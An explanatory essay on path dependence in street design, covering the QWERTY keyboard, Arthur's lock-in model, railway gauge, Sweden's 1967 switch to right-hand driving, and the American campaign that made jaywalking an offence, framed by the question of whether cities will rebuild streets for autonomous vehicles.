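# Path dependence in street design: how roads were rebuilt for cars, and whether autonomous vehicles will cause the same again

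## What path dependence is and how to recognise it in a street

Between about 1900 and 1970, cities rebuilt their streets for cars. Pedestrians, children, cyclists, carts and trams had shared the streets before. Self-driving cars now carry paying passengers on some of those streets. Understanding why the first rebuilding happened, and why so much of it lasted, helps to predict whether cities will rebuild for self-driving cars too.

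Economists call a process path-dependent when early events steer its outcome because each step makes it more beneficial to continue the same way. This happens through increasing returns, meaning that a choice gains value as more people make it or as they build more around it. Such a process can end in lock-in, a state in which switching to an alternative would take more money or effort than any one actor will put in, even if the alternative would be as good or better. The roadway, the part of a street between the curbs, is a plausible place to look for path dependence. It is now mostly reserved for vehicles, as a result of campaigns as well as engineering.

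An autonomous vehicle (AV), which many official texts call an automated vehicle, is a vehicle whose computer does all the driving, at least within set conditions. Those conditions, called its operating domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and times in which its makers designed it to drive itself. A robotaxi is an AV that carries paying passengers with no driver. A company that wants a larger operating domain can improve the vehicle or ask a city to make the street easier to drive by adding barriers, reserved lanes or special markings. If cities agreed to such requests on a large scale, they might rebuild their streets for AVs as they once did for cars.

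### From a keyboard to a general model

The standard example of path dependence is the QWERTY typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes a path-dependent sequence as one in which remote events, including chance ones, can strongly influence the eventual outcome. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, spent years after 1867 rearranging the keys of his machine so that its typebars would clash less often. Remington took over manufacture in 1873, but at the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival makers found ways to avoid the jamming, and some sold a keyboard called the Ideal, whose main row held ten letters that could spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as the mechanical reason for it was disappearing.

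David's explanation centres on touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and which its first teachers designed for Remington's QWERTY layout. A typist's training had to match the machine's layout, a condition David called technical interrelatedness. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, typists had more reason to learn the layout, which in turn gave offices more reason to buy the machines. Changing a machine's layout cost less than retraining typists, so manufacturers adopted QWERTY. In streets, too, either the vehicle or the people around it may have to adapt, and the cheaper option for whoever decides is not always the cheaper one for everybody.

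W. Brian Arthur, also at Stanford, worked out the general mechanism. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled people who choose between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. They arrive one at a time in random order. Suppose that type R naturally prefers option A and type S prefers option B, and write nA and nB for the numbers who have already chosen each. The payoffs might be:

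| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + nA | 8 + nB |
| Type S | 8 + nA | 10 + nB |

While the two counts stay close, everyone follows their own taste. An S chooses A over B when 8 + nA exceeds 10 + nB, which means A leads by more than 2. At a lead of exactly 2, an S is indifferent. Once A leads by 3, both types choose A, which lengthens the lead, so every later arrival chooses A too. The same happens with B if B leads by 3.

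With three Rs and three Ss, the outcome depends on the order in which they arrive, even though their tastes stay the same. If the Rs come first, A has three adopters when the first S arrives. That S gets 11 from A and 10 from B, so chooses A, and all six people end up with A. If the Ss come first, all six end up with B. If the two types alternate, A and B have three adopters each, and either could still take over. Suppose instead that each arrival is equally likely to be an R or an S, and that people who would get the same from both options choose the one their type prefers. The lead then moves up or down by one until one option is three ahead, after which everyone chooses it. This takes nine arrivals on average.

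The weaker the increasing returns, the larger the barrier, and the more time there is to change course. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical note on the model, gives the barrier as the gap in S's tastes divided by the value that one more adopter adds, here 2 divided by 1. In the version in *Path Dependence*, Puffert's survey of the field, it takes ten new adopters to add one unit of value, so the lead has to exceed 20.

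Undoing the result also becomes more expensive as A's lead grows. A subsidy of a little over 1 would get the next S to choose B when A is ahead by 3, but it would take more than 48 when A is ahead by 50. This is why Arthur concludes that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily shift a technology after lock-in.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the work, opens with an example about driving. Cars arrive on an island at about the same time, and drivers may keep to either side of the road. Once enough more drivers use one side than the other, everyone adopts it, and something as slight as a dog running into the road might determine which side that is. The paper also considers freight. If road and rail both become cheaper per ton as their traffic grows, a well-timed lobbying effort could tip a country towards one and leave the other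 short of investment from then on.

### What holds a street in place

Construction is the obvious mechanism. A city that has paid for paving, drains and bridges will keep using them as long as upkeep costs less than replacement. Puffert regards this kind of persistence as trivial because it ends when the equipment wears out. But the parts of a street wear out at different times. New paving has to meet the old curb, and a rebuilt block has to meet the next one, much as new railway wheels have to fit old track. A street can therefore keep its layout even after all its original materials have been replaced.

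Traffic rules work like the choice of which side to drive on in Arthur's island example. Drivers from other towns have to be able to read the traffic lights, so no town gains by inventing its own. Training adds to this effect, because drivers learn one set of habits and engineers learn from manuals such as the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), the United States' national standard for signs, signals and markings. An engineer who has learned a manual will tend to use it to design the next street.

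Changes in land use may be the slowest to undo. Once people have bought houses too far from work to walk, or shops have moved to where there is room to park, a wide road is worth more to them than it was to anyone when the city built it. Researchers have measured how long street networks persist.

A road also creates groups that will defend it, including its users and the businesses that sell to them. British railways are a well-studied parallel. Collieries and other firms owned many of the small coal wagons on the network, and regulation obliged the railways to haul even antiquated ones at set rates or compensate the owners. Puffert reports an estimate by Scott that larger wagons under railway control would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent, with a social rate of return of about 24 percent. Scott also found that few coal users benefited from the convenience of small deliveries,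 which Van Vleck had earlier cited in defence of the small wagons. The wagons stayed until Britain nationalised both railways and collieries after the Second World War, because no railway would have saved much until most of the old wagons were gone, and the owners' rights made removing them expensive.

### Persistence is not proof of a mistake

The best-known critics of these ideas are the economists S. J. Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), accept that the past shapes the present and deny that this shows anything has gone wrong. They separate three degrees of path dependence:

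- First degree: an early choice persists and nobody loses by it. Either side of the road will do.
- Second degree: the choice proves worse than some alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time, or the cost of putting it right exceeds the gain.
- Third degree: people knew of a better outcome, or could have known, and had a feasible way to reach it, yet did not.

Only third-degree path dependence is inefficient in their sense. A city that widened a street in 1930 and regrets it today shows second-degree path dependence if its engineers could not have foreseen the consequences, and third-degree if it knew of a better plan at the time and could have carried it out.

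Liebowitz and Margolis think third-degree cases are rare, and explain why with another of Arthur's examples, in which identical adopters choose between two options. Option A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 for every ten adoptions. Option B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten. Each newcomer takes A, because it is worth at least 10 while B, which nobody has adopted, is worth only 4. Yet B would have caught up after thirty adoptions, and after ninety it would be worth 31 against A's 19. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that anyone who knows these figures can make money from them. The owner of B, for example, could sell below cost at first and recover the loss later. A third-degree case can therefore last only if somebody knows that B is better but nobody can profit from knowing it.

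This argument works well for products but less well for streets, because nobody owns the idea of a shared roadway or can sell it at a loss to win early customers. Carmakers and dealers, unlike people on foot, had something to sell. However, a city controls its own streets, so it can coordinate a change in a way that thousands of separate typists could not. Its streets still have to match the vehicles, the national rules and the habits of drivers from elsewhere, which the city cannot change alone.

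The critics did more damage to the keyboard story. David had repeated a report that, in US Navy experiments in the 1940s, retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout repaid its cost within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis disputed the story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), then tracked down the Navy study and described it in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak machines gained 75 percent in speed, while 18 given extra training on QWERTY gained 28 percent. But the Navy measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut QWERTY's measured gain by almost half. August Dvorak, who held the patent on the rival layout, was the Navy's leading time-and-motion expert, and by one account he ran the experiment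 himself.

Puffert concludes that retraining would not be worthwhile, though QWERTY may still be somewhat inferior. Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies that put Dvorak's advantage at two to six percent at most, and the ergonomics specialist Donald Norman estimates about 10 percent. Puffert also points out that the critics never answered David's account of how typing instruction tipped the market toward QWERTY. The keyboard therefore remains a fair example of an early lead deciding an outcome, though the evidence that this outcome was an expensive error is weak.

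David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, replied that the three degrees of path dependence are of little use to historians and misleading for policy. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, gave fuller reasons. History can select among equally good outcomes, so whether it mattered is a separate question from whether it did harm. Where there are increasing returns, there is no theoretical reason to presume that the market found the best outcome, so people who claim it did also need to provide some evidence. David added that it is circular to argue that a bad outcome cannot last because someone would profit by correcting it. A fair account must also include what people spent on making a poor choice tolerable. For a street, this would include spending on barriers and footbridges that a different layout would not have needed.

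Much of this dispute is about which question to ask. David's question is more useful for explaining how streets came to look as they do. But anyone who claims that cities should have acted differently, or should spend money now to avoid a repeat, also has to answer the question Liebowitz and Margolis raise.

### A gauge that stayed and a rule that changed overnight

Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, shows how a local habit can become an international standard. The English engineer George Stephenson gained his experience on a coal tramway near Newcastle with a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, and used the same gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. According to Puffert, Stephenson's rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Later railways nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they would connect with, even when their engineers wanted a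 different one. Over half of the world's routes now use Stephenson's gauge, although engineers have usually favoured a broader one.

Railways could change gauge where enough of them wanted to. Six gauges were in wide use in North America by the 1870s, but most of that variety was gone by the end of the century. In the South, railways converted some 13,000 miles of track over two days in 1886. Spain's gauge had spread across the whole country before the value of matching its neighbours became clear, and when Puffert wrote, changing it had been ruled out because of the estimated $5 billion cost. Puffert attributes the losses mainly to builders being unable to foresee how traffic would develop, which makes this a second-degree case.

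Sweden managed a switch that looks harder. At 5 a.m. on Sunday, September 3, 1967, a country of 8 million people and 2 million motor vehicles switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Baldwin's *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, written for the US Department of Transportation, describes the preparations. In a 1955 referendum, 83 percent of voters had wanted to stay on the left. Parliament approved the change in May 1963 by almost six to one, largely because cross-border traffic was growing fast and the neighbouring countries drove on the right. A national commission then had four years to prepare. Workers replaced or added some 220,000 signs and revised about 800 traffic signals. Operators had to rebuild or replace much of a fleet of 7,000 buses, whose doors were on the wrong side. It helped that most cars already had the steering wheel on the left.

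The change cost over 600 million kronor, about $120 million, and the government recovered nearly all of it through a special tax on vehicles. Baldwin compared this with the cost of changing earlier, which would have been about 16 million kronor in 1943, 27 million in 1946 and 215 million in 1959. These figures have no stated correction for inflation, so they overstate the real rise, but Arthur's model would also predict a rising cost as vehicles and signs accumulate.

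Sweden's switch to driving on the right was not followed by the surge in road deaths that people had feared. Popular Science gives 1,077 deaths for 1967, against 1,313 in 1965. Sweden had also lowered its speed limits for the change, so the fall cannot all be attributed to the new side of the road, and total deaths later gradually rose again. Along with the switch, the law required pedestrians to obey signals and use nearby crossings from January 1967, and Stockholm added one-way streets and banned daytime parking in nearly all of its centre.

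Sweden's experience shows that lock-in can be undone when a government can set a date, compel everyone to switch at once and pay for the change. It is a less encouraging precedent for the physical street, because the Swedes changed a rule and the equipment that depended on it but left most roads, and all the buildings beside them, where they were. A city that wants to narrow its roadways cannot do so all at once, the way Sweden changed its rule at five o'clock on a Sunday morning.

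### Four tests for a street

According to David's 1999 paper, a historian has to show that several stable paths were open at some point, and that nobody chose among them mainly with the later consequences in mind. The mechanisms and costs described above add two more tests, making four. Passing all four would establish path dependence, but showing that the outcome was a mistake would require the further evidence that Liebowitz and Margolis ask for.

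1. **Rival outcomes were open early.** More than one way of sharing the street was workable and could have lasted. The best evidence is places with similar vehicles and similar wealth that settled on different arrangements. If every city arrived at the same street whatever its early history, the car itself explains the result.
2. **An identifiable event or campaign tipped the balance.** It need not have been an accident. On David's terms a deliberate campaign counts if its organisers gave little weight to the later effects now at issue. People who fought for room to drive in the 1920s could meet that condition for some effects and fail it for others.
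3. **A self-reinforcing mechanism followed.** Somebody has to be able to name it and show it at work, for instance a manual that made each new street resemble the last. An old curb may simply be old.
4. **Later switching was costly.** The cost may be money, time or political effort, and it matters who would have had to pay. A cheap and easy reversal counts against lock-in. An expensive one, like Sweden's, does not.

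## How pedestrians lost the roadway, 1900 to 1930

Most city streets had sidewalks by the middle of the nineteenth century, long before they had cars, according to Pooley, Emanuel and colleagues (2019) in *Introduction*, the opening essay to a set of studies of walking in four countries. Sidewalks gave pedestrians a place away from vehicles, but nobody expected them to stay there. Around 1900, Americans crossed the roadway wherever they liked, walked along it when that was easier, and stepped into it to reach streetcars. Pushcart sellers traded and children played in it. In 1914 the Chamber of Commerce in Rome, New York, was still asking people not to "visit in the street" or manicure their nails on the streetcar tracks, but its requests had limited success.

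The Rome story comes from *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, an extract from *Fighting Traffic* (2008) by Peter Norton, a historian at the University of Virginia. Later studies of this period usually start from Norton's account.

Traffic was slow enough that this sharing worked most of the time. The first cars in Kansas City went 5 to 15 miles per hour, according to *Kansas City invented the crime of ‘jaywalking’* (2026), a history by the local public radio station KCUR. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) found that the median state speed limit for cities in 1906 was 10 miles per hour, and that local authorities often set lower limits. Indiana's limit was 8 in 1906 and only 10 in 1919. But people bought cars because they were faster than horses and, unlike streetcars, didn't have to follow tracks, so Norton describes the car, when "used as intended," as "a misuser of streets."

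### What the courts said

Judges mostly started from the common-law rule that everyone has an equal right to the whole road, whether walking or driving. In 1913 a Chicago municipal judge ruled that the streets belonged to the city, "not to the automobilists". That year New York's Court of Appeals observed that the size and weight of cars could make them a serious danger, and put most of the responsibility for safety on drivers. A safety expert wrote in 1923 that juries also almost always gave the pedestrian the benefit of the doubt.

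Norton's examples include an Illinois judge who struck down a Joliet rule that made pedestrians use crosswalks and cross at right angles, but an appeal court reversed that decision in 1926. The case, *Benison v. Dembinsky*, began on a night of snow and sleet in November 1921. Julia Benison, a 60-year-old who cleaned a bank in the evenings, was walking home and had left a slushy sidewalk for the smooth asphalt of the roadway. John Dembinsky, driving the same way at 8 to 10 miles per hour and, by his own account, dazzled by an oncoming car, ran into her. She won $1,350 at a trial where the judge refused to let Dembinsky rely on the Joliet rule, partly because he thought no city had the power to adopt it. The appeal court ordered a new trial. It held that Illinois courts had repeatedly upheld such rules, and remarked that almost every municipality had one.

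The legal protection for walkers was therefore weaker than Norton's examples suggest, though the evidence conflicts on how much weaker. A 1926 traffic survey found no law to stop pedestrians from using any part of any Chicago street at any time, and Norton thinks the same was true in most cities. Few people obeyed the ordinances anyway, and few police officers enforced them, so in practice custom protected walkers more reliably than the law did.

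### The first response was to restrict cars

Norton estimates that traffic accidents killed probably well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, three or four times the toll of the decade before. About three-quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians. Many were children. Cities put up monuments to them, and newspapers drew the car as the Grim Reaper.

Most parents, pedestrians and police officers thought the way to stop the deaths was to slow cars down. Police could hardly enforce speed limits as low as 10 miles per hour, so people began to ask for governors, devices that stop a vehicle from going above a set speed. When the magazine *American City* surveyed police chiefs in 1926, 318 wanted their cities to require governors and 161 did not. The top speeds they had in mind ranged from 20 to 55 miles per hour and averaged about 35, so many of these chiefs wanted to prevent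 fast driving in cities without slowing cars to the pace of a horse.

Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati’s Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks* describes a bargain the city attempted in 1917. New laws limited cars to 8 miles per hour downtown and 15 in residential areas, and in return pedestrians had to keep to sidewalks and crosswalks. Police arrested a high school teacher, Ella Bright, who complained about the officer's manner. In August they arrested a woman who had hit an officer when he grabbed her arm as she crossed diagonally. Drivers generally ignored the speed limits, and traffic deaths continued.

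In June 1922 a small committee announced that it would collect signatures for an ordinance requiring cars to have a governor that would shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. An attorney chaired the committee, and its members included two railroad men and a letter carrier. Some 42,000 people signed, more than a tenth of the city's population, which put the measure on the ballot for November 1923.

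The local car trade was terrified and organised a "vote no" campaign. Its many allies included the Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council. Real estate agents predicted that property values would fall, and insurers predicted that rates would rise. Full-page advertisements warned that the ordinance would build a wall around the city, because no car without a governor could enter. Opponents also pointed out, correctly, that a driver could shift into neutral at the top of a hill and coast down as fast as the wheels would turn. Supporters could afford only quarter-page advertisements, which asked voters to think of their children's lives.

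The measure lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012. Only a third as many people voted for it as had signed the petition.

Money clearly played a part. About 2,200 donors gave $7,365.50 to the opposition, while the supporters had $1,392.66, all from one manufacturer, Walter Pentlarge, who had hit a four-year-old with his car in 1915. But the gap in votes was even wider than the gap in money. The opponents spent about 8 cents for each vote they won, and the supporters about 10. Doctors and trade unions also sided with the opposition, so it is hard to attribute the 87 percent vote to advertising alone. The vote was on whether one city should require a device that no other city required, not on who should have the roadway. The fear of a wall around Cincinnati was a fear that the city would be incompatible with others, much like a railway with its own gauge.

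American car clubs, dealers, makers and allied businesses called themselves "motordom". According to Norton, motordom learned from Cincinnati, more than from any other experience, that it would have to fight for the car's place in the city. Winning individual votes would not be enough while most people saw cars as intruders. Motordom needed streets where drivers belonged and pedestrians were responsible for their own safety. A slump in car sales in 1923 and 1924 added to the worry, since some in the trade thought crowded streets were putting buyers off.

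The idea was older than the vote. In 1920 Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, urged colleagues to persuade city people that "the streets are made for vehicles to run upon". In 1922 an editorial in *Engineering News-Record* called for "a radical revision of our conception of what a city street is for".

### How jaywalking became an offence

A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and at first a jaywalker was somebody who did not know how to walk in town. *Antedating of "Jaywalker"* (Shapiro, 2014) traces the earliest known example to a letter in the Kansas City *Star* of October 20, 1905. Its writer wanted pedestrians to keep to the right, and used the word for people who got in each other's way on the sidewalk. The letter also mentions the "jay driver", a term already in use for people who drove badly. A 1911 Kansas newspaper, quoted by World Wide Words, defined a jay driver as someone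 on a horse, in a car or on a bicycle who ignored the rules of the road.

By 1909, drivers had adopted "jaywalker" as an insult for pedestrians, who called them "joy riders". That year, the *Chicago Tribune* reported chauffeurs saying that their "joy riding" would hurt nobody if there were less "jay walking". By 1913, "jaywalker" usually meant someone who zigzagged across the street as if it were a field, oblivious to cars.

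Kansas City was the first city to enforce a law against jaywalking. Minneapolis and Boston had rules for pedestrians by 1910 but barely enforced them, Norton says in an interview with Hill (2025) in *Walk*. The Kansas City ordinance, which KCUR dates to 1911 and Norton to 1912, banned crossing anywhere but at crosswalks, with a fine of $5 to $50. Police made the first arrest under it, of Samuel Hebel, on January 25, 1912.

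Norton told KCUR that the motive was partly liability. As long as the street was open to everyone, a driver who hit somebody could not argue that the victim should have been elsewhere. An ordinance made that argument possible, and Dembinsky tried to use the Joliet rule this way. Rules about where to walk were therefore worth money to car clubs, dealers and insurers even if the police never fined anybody.

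Enforcement went badly. A Kansas City safety expert reported that pedestrians told police to stand aside, and that some women hit the officers with parasols. The police eased off. According to The Spokesman-Review's *100 years ago in Spokane*, Spokane passed a law around 1916, found it hard to enforce and repealed it, but was considering another by 1918. From 1915 cities also painted crosswalk lines, which most pedestrians ignored.

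Campaigners turned to ridicule instead, mostly during the "safety weeks" that many cities held. In Syracuse in December 1913, a man dressed as Santa Claus shouted at "jay walkers" through a megaphone. San Francisco pulled pedestrians into mock outdoor courtrooms in 1920 and lectured them in front of a crowd. Boy Scouts in Grand Rapids, Michigan, handed out cards in 1921 telling people they had been jaywalking. According to the cards, cutting corners had been acceptable when horses pulled the traffic, but "conditions have changed!" New York distributed 600,000 such cards in 1923. At a parade there the following year, a clown playing a jaywalker let a slow Model T bump him repeatedly from behind.

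Local branches of the National Safety Council, rather than motordom, organised many of the safety weeks, and these events often blamed drivers. The Council had grown out of efforts to prevent factory accidents. Some parades included floats with cars dressed up as demons. Motordom joined in and pushed attention towards pedestrians, with help from safety reformers who thought that teaching people to be careful was the practical approach.

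Pedestrians responded with insults for drivers. A St. Louis man complained in 1922 that people talked of jaywalkers "to console jay drivers", and the *Washington Post* argued in 1923 that the jay driver was the greater menace. The American Automobile Association, the national federation of car clubs, offered $25 for a word for a reckless motorist, and the winning entry was "flivverboob". Neither term lasted. Norton argues that no group as strong as motordom promoted "jay driver", and that the insult did not fit because people who resented drivers thought them arrogant rather than simple. Merriam-Webster's *Why Jaywalking is Called Jaywalking* says it is unclear why one word survived and the other did not. That view is safer, because "jay driver" appeared in print at least a year before "jaywalker", and the failure of a single word cannot show which of Norton's two reasons mattered.

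The car industry had more to gain from influencing newspapers. In 1924 the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major carmaker except Ford, set up an accident news service. It sent newspapers blank forms for reporting crashes, used the completed forms to decide who had been at fault, and sent back its conclusions with proposals for preventing accidents. Before any forms had come back, George Graham, who led the effort, announced that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents.

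Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, noticed that November that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90 percent of accidents, and he suspected a "smoke screen" for the industry. Norton searched five big newspapers and found 124 articles using some form of the word in 1924, against 119 in all the years up to 1922. The rise was sharp but began from a very low base, and the 1924 total is still only about one article every three days across five daily papers. Norton gives no count for his larger claim that articles blaming pedestrians without using the word also increased over the same period.

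Safety lessons in schools reached the next generation, and by the late 1920s the American Automobile Association (AAA) led the country in teaching them. In Detroit in 1925, a student jury tried a twelve-year-old for jaywalking before an audience of 1,300 schoolchildren and sentenced the defendant to a week of washing blackboards.

### Los Angeles writes the model

In 1923 the Automobile Club of Southern California persuaded the Los Angeles police to issue a "no jaywalking" order. The club put up 60 signs along Broadway at its own expense, but people ignored them. It then worked through the Los Angeles Traffic Commission, a coalition that car interests dominated, though it included the electric railways. The commission's president, Paul Hoffman, was Studebaker's top salesman in the region. In July 1924 the commission hired Miller McClintock, a 29-year-old former English teacher who was writing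 a Harvard doctorate on traffic, to draft an ordinance.

McClintock told the press that the old rule of equal rights in all parts of the roadway "must give way before the requirements ...". Under his ordinance, pedestrians crossing downtown streets had to use the crosswalks and obey traffic signals. Where there was no signal, drivers had to stop for a pedestrian who raised a hand. The council passed the ordinance over the mayor's veto, and it took effect on January 24, 1925.

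Norton attributes the ordinance's success to preparation. The automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement, and every radio station broadcast nightly talks on the new rules for the week before it began. The club also proposed a bond issue for pedestrian tunnels near schools, which voters approved, and chose the first 40 sites. When enforcement began, police mostly blew whistles and sent people back to the curb in front of onlookers. E. B. Lefferts, who ran the campaign for the club, thought ridicule far more effective than any other method. Ridicule also kept cases away from judges who might have ruled against the ordinance. Police began making more arrests only after months of warnings, and by the following winter a visiting reporter found that pedestrians had learned to obey the signals.

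The right to stop traffic with a raised hand was less successful. The *Los Angeles Times* reported no injuries from its use, because pedestrians did not believe that cars would stop and so did not try it.

The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety based its Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance of 1927–28 on the Los Angeles ordinance, but left out the pedestrian's right to stop traffic with a raised hand. The US Commerce Department officially recommended the model, and car clubs and manufacturers promoted it across the country. By late 1930, according to the interview with Hill, 23 cities outside California had adopted all or part of it, and New Jersey, New York and Wisconsin had made versions of it state law. Norton calls the model ordinance the ancestor of the typical American traffic code.

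Cities never enforced the pedestrian rules as written. Some fined people, some did not, and many ran a "safety drive" for a week or two and then lost interest. In Washington, D.C., M. O. Eldridge, an AAA executive whom the city had appointed as traffic director, had 83 pedestrians arrested in December 1925 and told reporters he hoped they would be jailed. Forty-five came to court, where the judge found them all guilty and released them on condition that they join a club invented on the spot, the "Careful Walkers' Club".

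### Did the public choose this?

Historians disagree about who was responsible for the change. Some argue that people preferred driving and cities adapted to that preference. John Rae, who wrote a standard history of the American car industry, describes a "love affair with the motor vehicle". Scott Bottles, in a study of Los Angeles, concludes that "the public decided" to make room for cars as an alternative to mass transit.

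Mark Foster and Clay McShane give more weight to planners and other elites. McShane found that planners and car interests were early allies, and that leading planners wanted to rebuild downtowns around the car while most residents still did not own one. Once a city had removed its streetcar rails and spread out, people who had preferred the streetcar had to take a bus or buy a car. Their car purchases therefore partly reflect the limited options they had left, and are not simply evidence that they preferred cars.

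Norton thinks both camps focus too much on the contest between cars and streetcars. In *What Are Streets For?*, the introduction to *Fighting Traffic*, Norton (2008) argues that the street had to change socially before anyone could rebuild it. Engineers could not design roads for fast driving while most people believed that fast driving did not belong in cities. Parents and pedestrians had judged the use of streets by what was just, and traffic engineers by what was efficient, which often counted against cars because they took up so much room. Motordom changed public opinion by appealing to freedom instead. In those terms, a low speed limit was an imposition on drivers, and favouring streetcars was interference with the market. Norton concludes that by 1930 most people agreed that most streets were chiefly for motor vehicles, and that even people who jaywalked would have used that word for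 it.

Norton also makes a good case against Bottles that Los Angeles is the least representative American city from which to infer what the public wanted. It had a small dense centre, mild weather and unusually many people who could afford a car. Its traffic rules, which suited the most car-friendly city in the country, became the model for places where cars had far less support.

Norton's account seems to give the campaign too much credit, and some of the evidence for this is Norton's own. Norton repeatedly says that drivers forced people out of the roadway by not stopping, and notes that many frightened pedestrians limited their own use of the street long before anybody handed them a card. Streetcars had already begun the process. When nineteenth-century cities let companies run electric streetcars along busy streets, they were putting through traffic ahead of other uses. Paul Barrett's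 study of Chicago adds a cause independent of the campaign. The city treated streets as a public responsibility but expected streetcar companies to pay their own way, largely because companies could collect fares and nobody could easily charge people for using a street.

*Controlling walking in Stockholm during the inter-war period* (Emanuel, 2019) tested Norton's thesis in Sweden. In 1920 Stockholm's chief of police, Gustaf Hårleman, worked with the Royal Automobile Club on rules to reserve the roadway mainly for vehicles. The city council accepted various rules for pedestrians but repeatedly refused to fine people who broke them. One councillor asked why the city should use fines to make people walk in a way that was not natural to them. Hårleman also tried to restrict drivers. In 1926 he proposed cutting the speed limit from 35 to 30 kilometres per hour. The next year he tried to make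 drivers give way to people crossing in the middle of a block, but motoring groups defeated that proposal.

Stockholm had its own insult for pedestrians, "giddy geese", and held its own safety weeks from the 1930s. But official blame for accidents shifted from pedestrians to drivers, the opposite of the shift in American newspapers. The city's accident reports attributed 85 percent of collisions between pedestrians and cars to the pedestrian in 1914, and 70 percent to the driver in 1927. Emanuel concludes that the street did shift towards motorists, but not completely.

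In Santiago, Chile, far fewer people owned cars than in the United States. Emanuel reports Tomás Errázuriz's findings on the city from 1900 to 1930. The press there also began to describe pedestrians as reckless, and the authorities tried decrees and education, which largely failed. People got out of the way of cars anyway because they were afraid of being killed.

Britain never adopted a general jaywalking law, but drivers still got most of the roadway. Since the 1930s British governments have relied on better crossings and road safety education, as Moran describes in *Crossing the Road in Britain, 1931–1976*. Between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., one later trial fined people up to £20 for stepping over a red line painted along the curb. *Pedestrian Crossings*, a history of British crossings, describes it as the first time pedestrians in Britain had been subject to any rules. Yet Pooley and colleagues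 find that British transport planners hardly considered walking, and that engineers in many places designed junctions and signals to hold pedestrians back and keep motor traffic flowing.

Motorists pressed their case in all of these places, so none of them is a clean test. Still, the pattern suggests that fast cars would have pushed most people out of busy roadways even without motordom's campaign. The campaign better explains why the change was so quick and thorough in the United States, and why Americans wrote it into law and came to see pedestrians as the ones at fault.

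### The four tests, as of 1930

Other arrangements were possible at the start. Stockholm had rules without fines, Britain had no general rule, and two-thirds of the American police chiefs in the 1926 survey wanted cars fitted with speed governors. Los Angeles itself began with a law that let a pedestrian stop traffic. But these differences concern how far pedestrians gave way and on what terms. None of the places compared was a city full of fast cars where people still used busy roadways as they had in 1900, so the first test is only partly met.

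The second test requires an identifiable event or campaign, and there was one between the Cincinnati vote and the model ordinance. David's condition, that those involved gave little weight to the later consequences, is harder to meet. Hayes and McClintock openly wanted streets to be mainly for vehicles, so in taking the roadway from pedestrians they achieved their goal. There is less evidence that a car dealer in 1924 was thinking about what cities would look like in 1970. The campaign therefore fits the theory better as a cause of the later effects on cities than as a cause of the jaywalking law.

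Pedestrians' loss of the roadway also reinforced itself, or at least began to. Each city that adopted the model ordinance made it a more obvious choice for the next, and children who learned the rules at school grew up expecting everyone to follow them. Danger may have had a stronger effect, because when people leave the roadway, drivers can go faster, which makes it more dangerous and pushes more people out. This loop is an inference from the accounts of Norton and Errázuriz, and confirming it would require data on vehicle speeds and pedestrian numbers.

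The case for lock-in in 1930 is weak on the fourth test, the cost of switching back. The changes by then were mostly to rules, habits and road markings. A council can repeal an ordinance by a vote, and Kansas City eventually became the first major American city to do so completely, according to a second KCUR report (2026). Habits and fear of traffic would have taken longer to change. But most of the spending on wider roadways and urban highways came later, so a city that switched back in 1930 would have had very little to tear up.

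## How traffic signals, signs and painted lines became standard

By 1930 every major American city and many small towns had at least one electric traffic signal, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Brief History of the Stoplight* (2018). From the 1920s onward, engineers and officials wrote national rules for signals, signs and painted lines, known together as traffic control devices. They based many of the rules on the number and speed of vehicles.

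### From protecting pedestrians to controlling them

John Peake Knight, a railway superintendent, designed the first traffic signal largely to protect pedestrians. Around 1860, London's traffic was killing about one pedestrian a week, and the rate roughly quadrupled over the next six years. Knight's signal, described in Engelsberg Ideas' *How the traffic light changed the world*, went into use outside Parliament on December 10, 1868. It was a 24-foot post with two arms, and red and green gas lamps for use at night. A policeman raised the arms to stop horse traffic while people crossed.

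Three weeks later, leaking gas exploded in a policeman's face. TfL (2018), London's transport authority, says this is why the signal came down after a month. But *The Times* was still printing joke letters on behalf of the idle post in January 1872, so it evidently stood for several years. Drivers also often ignored the signal, which left pedestrians believing they were safe when they were not.

American signals began as a way to protect police officers who directed traffic from the middle of the street. In 1912 Lester Wire, a Salt Lake City police sergeant, put red and green lights above an intersection and moved the officer into a box on a pole. Cleveland switched on a signal by the engineer James Hoge on August 5, 1914. American City & County's *In our century* describes the officer's raised booth at the corner, linked to fire headquarters so that the officer could clear the way for engines.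 Transportation History's *1914* (2024) lists members of the Cleveland Automobile Club and railroad representatives among the guests at the switching-on.

After a year, Cleveland's director of public safety wrote that the signal made the crossing safer, sped up traffic and "largely controls pedestrians in their movements across the street". Officials there counted controlling pedestrians as a benefit, whereas Knight had wanted to stop vehicles so that people could cross.

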